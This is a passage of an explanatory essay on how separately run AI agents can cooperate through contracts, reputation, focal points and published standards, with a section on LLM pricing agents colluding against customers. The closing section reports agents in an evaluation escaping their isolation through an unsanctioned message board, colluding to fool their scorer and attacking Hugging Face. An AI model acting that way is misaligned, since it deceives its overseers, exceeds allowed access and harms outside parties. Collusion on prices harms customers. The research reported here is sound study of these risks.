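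Showing the models the histories of a partner's partners reduced the gain from 32 to 23 per cent, although in theory this information makes punishment credible. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to fall when histories were longer or when another round was more likely, even though a higher chance of another round should encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with long histories. A designer could respond by computing each agent's standing in ordinary software and showing the agents only the result, though *CoopEval* didn't test this.

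An agent can also do badly even when the average payoff is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen earned 1.78. The estimate for Claude is very uncertain because the researchers repeated each combination only three times. But a contract can both encourage cooperation and shift payoffs from one player to another, so an operator should check what its agent is signing.

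### Newer models and messier markets

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on agreements that nobody enforces. In each game, a customer and a supplier agreed on payments and deliveries over eleven weeks. The model played one role, and its partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did, much like grim trigger. The models still broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role.

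GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, broke the contract most often, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. This is the last-round problem in practice, since the supplier had nothing left to withhold. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, broke the contract in 42 per cent of games. In one game it delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches.

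Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that they were in a repeated relationship, reduced the rate to between 3 and 13 per cent. It also reduced their earnings, so an operator acting alone gives up income by adding such an instruction unless its partners can see it and respond to it. Sajja and colleagues conclude that robust compliance will need real institutional incentives.

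*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares mechanisms in a more complicated market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3, an older model, produced different goods and had to barter for the ones they needed. An agent could accept a trade and then keep both sides' goods. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added agents programmed to cheat. The honest agents earned an average of 1,209 with free communication but no formal mechanism, 1,556 with a mediator, 1,130 with contracts and 1,105 with public reputation scores.

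Contracts did so much worse than in *CoopEval* because the agents had to propose, review and sign a new one for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades that way, compared with 12,563 with no formal mechanism. Agents rejected many proposals or let them expire, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a unit of goods. Using the mediator took one step and cost nothing.

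Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small difference between contracts and reputation means little, but the fall in trade under contracts is too large to dismiss. That fall matters less for the purchasing agents' request limit than for bartering, because two operators could sign one standing contract to cover every request, as the players in *CoopEval* did for a whole game. The case for a mediator would be stronger if a rule required fresh negotiation for each transaction.

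Penalties also work only if the agent tries to avoid them. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments, a single agent running a Grok model received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within an hour of simulated time, and offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. The researchers note that the main offender's prompt had steered it toward this behavior. An operator that tells its agent to get to the stock first no matter what could make it just as insensitive to penalties. Only a mechanism that blocks the extra requests or penalizes the operator itself would then protect the others.

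### Identity, reputation and payment on the open web

Companies have begun to build some of what these mechanisms require, mainly so that shops can deal with customers' agents.

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets an operator sign each request its agent sends. The website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same method to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. With signed requests, a supplier could count an operator's traffic even if it came from many network addresses. The operator can also keep the same key when it changes models, whereas a cryptographic proof of which model ran would change. A lasting key suits repetition and reputation, because the operator has to bear the consequences. But a signature identifies only a key, so an operator could register another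 key under a different company name unless whoever approves the keys checks who is behind them.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the public blockchain Ethereum, describes registries in which agents can hold a lasting identity and clients can leave feedback about them. The proposal warns that fake accounts could inflate an agent's reputation, the problem that a fee or waiting period for newcomers is meant to solve. Clients might also give good feedback to a purchasing agent that floods the supplier's server on their behalf, so the registry would need reports from the supplier to support a request limit.

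Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to show what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A mandate could help settle a dispute about a purchase, but it doesn't cover how often the agent queried the shop first. Coinbase's x402 protocol, also from 2025, is more useful for enforcing the request limit because a server can respond to a request by requiring a small payment, which the agent makes before trying again. A supplier could use this to charge for requests above the limit, without a contract between the two buyers.

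The charge works only if it is large enough. If exceeding the limit costs an operator more than 1, both agents keep to the limit and each operator earns 2. If the charge is 0.9, an operator whose agent alone exceeds the limit still earns 2.1, which is more than 2, so both agents exceed it. Each operator then earns 0.1 instead of the 1 it would earn with no charge, and the supplier collects 0.9 from each.

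## Getting separate agents onto the same rule without talking

A charge of more than 1 for exceeding the limit leaves each purchasing agent with one best choice. But most mechanisms that support cooperation leave many stable policies, often including universal defection. Agents that can't talk therefore need to settle on an equilibrium that is both good and the same for all of them.

Suppose the two purchasing agents have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and each responds to any departure from its policy by exceeding the limit for good. All four of these policies are then stable:

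| Policy | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always honour the limit | 2 | 2 |
| A exceeds it every fourth round, B always honours it | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| B exceeds it every fourth round, A always honours it | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Both always exceed it | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A's operator chooses the policy that favours A, while B's operator expects both agents to honour the limit every time. In the fourth round A exceeds the limit, B treats this as a breach, and both agents exceed it from then on. This happens even though both policies were cooperative and both agents worked as intended.

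A contract can rule out the bad outcomes, but only after the operators have chosen which contract to sign.

### Two operators who prefer different splits

The equal policy is an obvious candidate when the operators are identical, but a candidate is harder to find when they differ. Suppose the supplier drops its fixed limit and announces that its server can handle 60 extra requests a minute from the two agents together. If the agents stay within that total, each operator gets 1, plus another 1 for every 10 extra requests for operator A and every 20 for operator B, which can't use more than 40. If they ask for more than 60, the server slows down and each operator gets 1, as it does when both exceed the fixed limit.

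Any split that uses all 60 requests is a Nash equilibrium. An agent that asks for more slows the server, and one that asks for less gives up useful requests. At least three splits look fair:

| Principle | Requests for A | Requests for B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 20 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal requests | 30 | 30 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Equal relative concessions | 36 | 24 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

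Gauthier defended equal relative concessions in *Morals by Agreement*, under the name "minimax relative concession". Each party begins by claiming the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than if they failed to agree. A claims all 60 requests, for a payoff of 7, and B claims 40, for a payoff of 3. A party that accepts a payoff of *u* then makes a relative concession of

(*u*<sub>max</sub> − *u*)/(*u*<sub>max</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>),

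where *u*<sub>max</sub> is the payoff it claimed and *u*<sub>0</sub> is its payoff without agreement, here 1. Gauthier's rule selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

If each agent gets 30 requests, A concedes (7 − 4)/(7 − 1), or 1/2, while B concedes (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 1), or 1/4. Moving requests from B to A lowers A's concession and raises B's, until both equal 0.4 when A has 36 requests and B has 24.

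Because the rule compares fractions, the operators don't have to measure their payoffs in the same unit. The equal-gains split, by contrast, would change if B counted its gains in pence instead of pounds.

But Gauthier's rule has respectable rivals. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, which here gives each agent 30 requests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution satisfies every plausible requirement. Nash's can leave a party worse off when new outcomes that favour that party become possible. Gauthier's avoids this, but in larger groups it can give some members reason to reopen the division among themselves. So one agent may follow Gauthier and ask for 36 requests while the other follows Nash and asks for 30. Their combined 66 requests slow the server down, and each operator gets 1.

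The rule also depends on facts that the agents can't exchange. If B's operator could convince A that B can use all 60 requests, B's share would rise from 24 to 30. If B really had another supplier and could earn 2 without an agreement, its share would rise to 33. An agent that can't check such facts can't be sure that it and its counterpart are applying the formula to the same numbers.

Sugden interprets constrained maximisation as a way of matching other people's expectations. In his view, an agent's part in a joint plan is whatever the others expect it to do. If everyone expects a split of 30 and 30, an agent that asks for 36 because of Gauthier's formula will slow the server, however good the formula is. This interpretation describes the designer's problem well, but it doesn't explain how strangers come to expect the same thing.

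### Focal points and shared habits

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People often coordinate on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin will mostly say heads, although matching on tails would win the same prize.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of salience, following earlier experiments with people. With primary salience, a player tends to give whatever answer comes to mind. With secondary salience, a player predicts what will come to the other player's mind. With Schelling salience, a player looks for a principle that singles out one answer. For the server, a split of 30 and 30 is salient in all three ways. Finding the split of 36 and 24 requires a formula and knowledge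 of both operators' profits.

Selection can favour equal splits too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a population in which randomly paired agents ask for a third, a half or two-thirds of a good, and get nothing if their requests add up to more than the whole. Under replicator dynamics, most starting mixtures end with everyone asking for half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one of these mixtures, in which half the agents start by asking for two-thirds, a third ask for half, and a sixth ask for a third.

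The modest agents do best at first because they always get the third they ask for, while those asking for half average 0.25 and the greedy ones average 0.11. The greedy agents therefore become rarer, and once they make up less than a third of the population, asking for half earns the most. Operators who copy whatever earns most could reach an equal split in the same way, but only after many failed encounters. The model has only one good to divide, so it can't show whether "equal" should mean equal requests or equal gains.

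Language models may be able to skip some of this learning. Developers train them on much of the same text, so models may share ideas about fair division and polite behaviour on a server before they meet. But shared ideas help only if they lead the agents to the same option. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, note that players who find different things salient may have no focal point in common. If equal requests are the obvious rule to A and equal gains are the obvious rule to B, each agent will confidently follow a different rule.

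### Cooperative policies that miss each other

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are the most extreme case. If a variable is spelled "honour" in A's program and "honor" in B's, the programs don't match, so both agents exceed the limit.

Programs that respond to each other's behaviour can cooperate even if they have no code in common. In his 2022 note on the compatibility of such programs, Oesterheld proved that his simulating program and the proof-searching FairBot cooperate with each other. The programmers need not have agreed on a method.

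Caution can also prevent cooperation. If two agents each wait for the other to honour the limit first, both will exceed it indefinitely. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of a similar deadlock, in which two driverless Waymo cars are stuck at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Giving way works with human drivers, who tend to move ahead, but it fails when the other car follows the same rule.

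The purchasing agents would have this problem if scarce stock appeared once an hour and the server could handle only one agent at a time. The agent that goes first gets the best of the stock, and the one that waits a minute gets most of what it needs. If both rush in, the server slows down, and if both wait, other buyers take everything.

| | Other agent goes first | Other agent waits |
|---|---|---|
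| **This agent goes first** | 1 | 3 |
| **This agent waits** | 2 | 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent goes first and the other waits, and each operator prefers the one that favours its own agent. A rule shared by both agents can produce either equilibrium only if it refers to something that distinguishes them. Without such a cue, the best two identical agents can do in equilibrium is to each go first at random three times in four, which earns each operator 1.5 on average. Taking turns would earn each operator an average of 2.5.

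### Allowing for differences without rewarding exploitation

A rule can allow for honest differences if it depends on how another agent's behaviour affects the payoffs, and not on how that agent's operator worded or justified its policy. To prevent exploitation, the rule must also ensure that the other agent never earns more by departing from it than by complying.

Suppose A's agent expects a split of 36 and 24 but sees B's agent ask for 40. If A always insists on 36, each operator gets 1. If A always gives way and takes 20, B earns 3 instead of 2.2, so B has an incentive to ask for too much. A can instead give way with probability *p*. B then averages 1 + 2*p*, which is no more than 2.2 as long as *p* is at most 0.6. When *p* is 0.6, A also averages 2.2, more than double what it gets by always insisting, and B gains nothing by asking for too much.

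B's agent can treat A the same way. It thinks A is entitled to 20 requests, so it can give way to A's demand for 36 up to five times in nine without letting A average more than 3. If both agents give way as often as these limits allow, at least one does so 82 per cent of the time. A then averages 3 and B averages 2.2, which is what each would have earned under the split the other thought fair. Giving way slightly less often would make excessive demands a losing strategy.

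For this to work, the agents have to see each other's requests before the server slows down, and they have to choose at random in the right proportions. Language models are bad at the second task. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models playing a game that rewards unpredictability chose nearly the same action every time. Even when the prompt gave them the probabilities to use, they usually took the likelier action. With a randomising tool, all of them followed prescribed probabilities closely, but some didn't use the tool when their own prize rose. A designer should therefore put the random draw in ordinary code that the model can't override.

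### Do language models converge?

Ballestero and colleagues tested this most directly. They asked 16 language models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group of people simply had to answer. Another earned a reward for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different answer. The models got matching instructions, and each answered every question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed:

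| | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models changed their answers when they had a reason to match, instead of just repeating their favourites. They named the number 1 about 6 per cent of the time without that reason and 79 per cent of the time with it. They also switched towards "e", the most common letter in English. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points, so the models seem to have relied more on common knowledge of what stands out than on knowing who they were playing.

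Language models had more trouble differing from their copies than matching them. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made the same choice as its copy 93 per cent of the time when rewarded for differing. Raising the randomness of the models' output helped them differ but made them worse at matching. These results suggest that language models are better suited to rules that ask the same thing of every agent than to rules that give agents different roles, such as going first and waiting.

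Naming a city is also easier than agreeing on what a signal means. In a game that Hayler and colleagues used, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to name the animal. A right answer earns them 10 together, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light for free, but nobody has told the players what the light means. She can also give up 5 to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees a total of 5. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling is worth 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

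Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned on the light for a cat, which worked well when its partner was a copy of itself. In one game it was paired with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent, and usually turned on the light whichever animal it saw. It did worse because it believed in a shared convention that did not exist.

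The two studies are consistent because 1 stands out more than any other number, whereas a light can stand for a cat or a dog equally well. An agent that looks for the light's natural meaning will settle on one, but this does not tell it which meaning its partner chose. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs for a game in which the players could match either on the lever that paid most or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. An operator who hopes that other agents will do the obvious thing has to consider whether payoffs or labels will be obvious to them.

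Stronger models don't reliably solve this. In the light game, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice coordination questions and found no clear benefit from more reasoning. Some of the longest explanations ended with the model picking the first option on a shuffled list, which would not help it match a partner who saw the options in a different order.

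### When the agents want different outcomes

Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a game closer to the division of the server. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, each loses a fifth of that value. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium, so the players want to agree but prefer different divisions.

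With an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 when the researchers matched its choices with those of human players, who averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its human partners got only 18.8. The larger model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player, so the board provided a cue for dividing the disks between players. A shared server has no such layout unless somebody supplies an equivalent, such as an order of accounts.

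Agents from different developers may disagree more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) included a game in which matching on one option paid the players 10 and 7, and matching on the other paid 7 and 10. The researchers also ran it with the payoffs swapped. Any designer can use the same swap to tell a model that favours its own operator from one that just tends to pick the first label.

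### More agents and mixed developers

Matching gets much harder in a group. Across the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, 79 per cent of answers to the number question were 1 when matching was rewarded. If agents chose independently at that rate, three of them would all choose 1 about half the time, and ten would do so about 9 per cent of the time. A rule that needs every agent to pick the same option therefore requires a far stronger focal point than one that needs only most of them to.

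There is less direct evidence on groups, but Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, found that groups mixing two models converge less than groups of one model. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents searched for a target number, and agents often recognised in their reasoning that the group was oscillating. An agent can recognise this pattern without knowing how to stop it. If ten agents all notice that the server is slow and cut their requests by half, they will then find it idle and all speed up. To break the cycle, some of them have to respond differently from the rest.

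### Which rules need a published standard

Agents can follow a shared policy without prior contact when everyone has to do the same thing, one version of the policy clearly stands out, and small differences in interpretation do little harm. Keeping to the supplier's published limit comes close to meeting these conditions, but partly because the supplier has already told every agent which number to use. Two agents might also divide a visible quantity, such as requests, equally without being told to, but agreement between different models was only 52 per cent, which is too low to rely on.

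A policy that depends on an arbitrary choice needs a published standard. Such choices include the exact text of a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, the meaning of a signal, who goes first, what counts as a breach, and how long retaliation lasts. Agents that disagree on the last two can mistake cooperation for cheating. When the agents have different operators, the standard must also name the quantity to be divided, because "split it fairly" can mean 20, 30 or 36 requests for A.

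Hayler and colleagues tested a weaker form of standard, a short text of general principles that separate developers could all add to their agents' prompts. Agents were told to avoid any convention or role assignment that they could swap for an equally good one. With this text, models consistently removed the wall in the light game. It reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when models wrote programs in advance, and it made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

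General principles of this kind can steer agents away from a risky guess, but two agents that both avoid arbitrary roles still won't know which should go first when the stock appears. A standard can settle that with a rule such as "the account with the lower number goes first in odd hours, and the other in even hours". Each operator then averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, because going first out of turn earns 1 instead of 2, and waiting out of turn earns 0 instead of 3. Publishing this rule is therefore enough to make it self-enforcing, provided each operator expects the other to have adopted it. Publishing a request limit isn't enough in a single encounter, because an operator still gains by breaking it alone.

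## Testing whether a shared policy holds, and whom it harms

Two purchasing agents may keep to the request limit for a month because neither operator would gain by breaking it, or because nobody has tried breaking it. The usage logs look the same either way, so a tester has to change the conditions and see whether the agents' behaviour changes.

### Five tests on two purchasing agents

Suppose the two agents have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and the supplier publishes how many requests each account sent. Both use grim trigger, so one breach ends their cooperation for good. A pairing lasts five rounds on average, so each operator expects to earn 10 from it.

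The first test replaces one agent with a defector that always exceeds the limit. The defector's operator gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. It would have earned 10 by complying, so the policy passes. The defector does earn more than its partner, which averages 4, but an operator deciding what to deploy cares about how much it would earn itself from defecting or complying.

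The test needs many pairings because the loss from defecting varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. One pairing in five ends after a single round, and in those the defector comes out ahead by 1. Ten pairings barely reveal the average loss, but a hundred show it clearly. The test also needs more than one kind of defector. An agent that complies until a round it knows to be the last, and then breaks the limit, gains 1 even if cruder cheats clearly lose under the policy. A tester can't try every possible breach, but can give another model the text of the policy and reward it for finding the most profitable one.

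If the defector gains, the size of the gain helps to locate the fault. A defector that averages about 12 instead of 7 earns what it would if only one breach in ten showed up in the supplier's log. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how much the future must matter when some breaches go unnoticed. With the payoffs used here and a probability ρ of detecting each breach, the chance of meeting again must be at least 1/(1 + ρ) for the policy to hold. If that chance is 80 per cent, at least one breach in four has to show up in the log.

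In the next stage of testing, operators see what each kind of agent earned and can change their models and instructions, and this is repeated several times. *CoopEval* simulated this process with six models, but real operators can also invent new agents. A policy that passed the defector test can fail at this stage. An agent that honours the limit but never checks the log earns 10 with other compliant agents, the same as one that checks, so operators will drop checking if it reduces earnings at all. A defector averages 15 against an agent that never checks, so breaking the limit earns more than honouring it once more than three in eight agents have stopped checking.

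The next test adds unfamiliar agents, with different developers, prompts or software. One of them might exceed the limit out of caution in the first round, then copy whatever its partner did last. The original agent would treat the first round as a breach and retaliate permanently. The newcomer would average 6.2 and the original agent 5.6. This result would show that the policy works only among agents that already know it, and that its rule on retaliation is too harsh for other agents. It would not show that operators gain by cheating, since both agents would have earned 10 by complying.

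The next test is to hide the log or fill it with figures from unrelated accounts. If the log was sustaining the policy, both agents should start exceeding the limit, and each operator's total should fall from 10 to 5. Cooperation between Duclaux and colleagues' programs also collapsed when deviations were undetectable. A collapse in this test is reassuring because it confirms that the log was sustaining compliance. If the agents keep complying, as some models kept cooperating when Kundu and colleagues gave them similarity scores based on coin flips, the designer doesn't know why they comply or what would make them stop.

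Finally, testers should repeat the tests after every update to a model or prompt. Because operators can change their agents without telling anyone, some tests should be unannounced and look like ordinary purchases. Repeating every test may take too long, since a full simulation took Keppo and colleagues two to three days. If there is time for only two, testers should probably keep the defector test and the missing-log test, because they check whether the agents still retaliate and still respond to the evidence.

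### Habit, kindness and common instructions

An agent can honour the limit for reasons unrelated to its operator's payoff. It may have learned in training to obey posted rules, or to be considerate. Or both operators may have put the same instruction in their prompts. While compliance pays, all of these look like a self-enforcing policy. Changing the incentives can separate them:

| Change | Self-enforcing policy | Habit | Kindness | Common instructions |
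|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent will honour the limit whatever happens | Exceeds | Honours | Honours | Honours |
| The server has spare capacity, so extra requests slow nobody | Exceeds | Honours | Exceeds | Honours |
| One operator deletes its instruction to honour the limit | Honours | Honours | Honours | That operator's agent exceeds |

Real agents will often have several of these motives at once, so it helps to change the incentives gradually, for example by lowering the chance of meeting again from 80 to 20 per cent. Compliance that rests on self-interest should drop when the chance reaches around 50 per cent, while compliance from habit should hardly change.

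There is some evidence that AI agents act out of kindness, or at least a concern with fairness. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language models shared network capacity, much as the purchasing agents share a server, and also played a game in which competing firms choose how much to produce. When the prompts covered several rounds and the players' interests weren't directly opposed, the models tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium. Fairness was central to their written reasoning. But an operator that replaces a fair-minded agent with a less scrupulous one gets 3 instead of 2 unless something else deters the breach.

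### When the shared policy is a high price

A request limit set by the supplier probably benefits everyone who uses the server. But the payoffs can be the same when the two agents are sellers, "honour" means keeping the price high, and "exceed" means undercutting the other seller. Customers then pay for the sellers' gain from cooperating, and the table doesn't include the customers' losses. Inspection, repetition and the other mechanisms that protect a request limit can therefore also protect a cartel's price.

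Concern about pricing software predates language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020 by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method that learns through trial and error which action brings the highest reward. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. Critics doubted that firms would use such software because it needed long and costly training.

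Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent could see both sellers' past prices and its own seller's past sales and profits. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the prompt suggested colluding. They could communicate only through their prices. If each seller chose the price that maximised its profit in a single period, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

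Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Prices averaged 1.69 with the first, which included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the second, which included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", prices were substantially higher and profits were close to a monopolist's. An operator could write either prompt in good faith. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the second prompt in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

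To test whether concern about a price war affected the agents' prices, the researchers restarted the simulations from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. So the concerns the agents wrote down influenced their prices, at least slightly.

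The high price is self-enforcing only if the retaliation is also strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, an agent responded to a rival's cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. The estimates imply that this cut would eventually reach about 0.02 if the rival kept its price down. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops permanently to 1.60, the other eventually comes down only to 1.76, and the first seller's profit rises from 32.7 to 34.7 per period. On these figures undercutting is profitable, so the agents kept prices high even though the retaliation was too weak to deter it.

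The estimates come from ordinary play, so a drastic cut might have provoked harsher retaliation. Fish and colleagues also paired agents with different prompts, and the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. But this compares two sellers in the same pairing, not whether an operator would have gained by switching prompts. Either way, customers pay too much as long as no seller discovers that a price cut would be profitable.

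### Trying to break a cartel

Keppo and colleagues ran cartel experiments that resemble several of the tests above. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Each condition had ten runs. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits almost as much as current ones, while "myopic" agents considered only the current period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level of 1.47 |
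|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
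| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Hiding past prices and introducing an unfamiliar kind of seller both badly weakened the cartel. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. So the unfamiliar agents in a test should differ in how they make decisions, not just in capability.

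Enforcement explains only part of these results. In Keppo and colleagues' theory, both sellers must be patient to sustain a high price, but prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level when only one was patient. Ordinary self-interest explains some of this, since a seller can profitably charge more when its rival's price is high. In one run the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. The myopic agent's most profitable price would have been about 1.55, but charging 1.60 cost it less than 1 per cent of its profit, so the higher price could have been due to imprecision.

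The wording of the instructions matters too. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should weaken the threat of future punishment, but the average price stayed at 1.69. When Keppo and colleagues told agents to ignore the future altogether, the agents competed. A regulator or designer testing whether patience sustains a price therefore has to change the agents' patience by a lot.

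*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival. Margins increased when both stations used pricing software, but not when only one did. Sellers using the same model may also price alike without responding to each other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case for two sellers that rely on one pre-trained model with its own bias.

Collusion does not have to involve a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets between them without communicating. Purchasing agents could do something similar at a seller's expense. In another of Fish and colleagues' experiments, two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. When their prompts included the point that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5 per cent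 of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent when the prompts included the point that higher bids win more often. The auctioneer lost the difference. A policy of taking turns, which may be harmless when agents share the supplier's server, would harm the supplier if they used it to decide who wins its auctions.

### Parallel prices without an agreement

Whether a high price breaks competition law usually depends on how the firms arrived at it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff has to show some kind of agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself establish one, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs more than an allegation of parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Two sellers that watch each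 other and independently keep their prices high therefore don't violate Section 1. Courts look for further evidence, known as "plus factors", such as messages between the firms or actions that would make no business sense without an agreement.

European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Firms may still adapt independently to what they see their competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Messages sent through a shared computer system can provide other evidence of coordination. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking platform had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part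 in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it.

California has made parallel conduct easier to challenge. Under a law in force since January 2026, a plaintiff alleging a conspiracy under the state's antitrust law no longer has to plead facts tending to rule out independent action, but still has to make the conspiracy plausible.

The pricing by Fish and colleagues' agents would be hard to prosecute under these rules, since the agents exchanged no messages and their operators agreed on nothing. The agents in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* left much clearer evidence, because they had an optional chat channel and models from every major developer used it to form cartels. One agent proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next cycle and that nobody undercut. The extent to which an operator would be liable for such messages if it knew nothing about them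 is less settled. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The risk to a designer depends on the mechanism as well as on the subject of the policy. A contract, a mediator or a jointly adopted standard is evidence of an agreement, so competitors shouldn't use one to fix prices or divide customers. Repeated encounters and similar reasoning may keep prices just as high without any agreement. The mechanisms that come closest to working "without coordination" are therefore the hardest for competition law to reach.

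Before adopting a policy, the operators should work out how it would affect everyone else who uses the market, including customers, suppliers and smaller rivals. They should also check what the mechanism reveals. Each buyer can see from the supplier's published log how actively its rival is shopping. A log that showed only whether each account had kept to the limit would still expose breaches, but would be less useful for colluding on anything else. Keppo and colleagues likewise think their results support restricting the data that competitors share. They note that the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing. Operators can also tell their agents not to collude. GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction in Keppo and colleagues' tests, but the operator would need to repeat the test after each update.

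### Twelve hundred agents with one operator

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

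Some agents ended or wrecked their own runs to gain information that only other agents could use. Duclaux and colleagues cite this as an example of collaboration that appeared individually irrational. But several of these agents believed they had seen something that would disqualify them, and recruiters on the board sought out agents with little budget left. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses nothing by helping, so it isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other agents seemed to have more to lose. One wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but went ahead, citing fairness and the value to many others.

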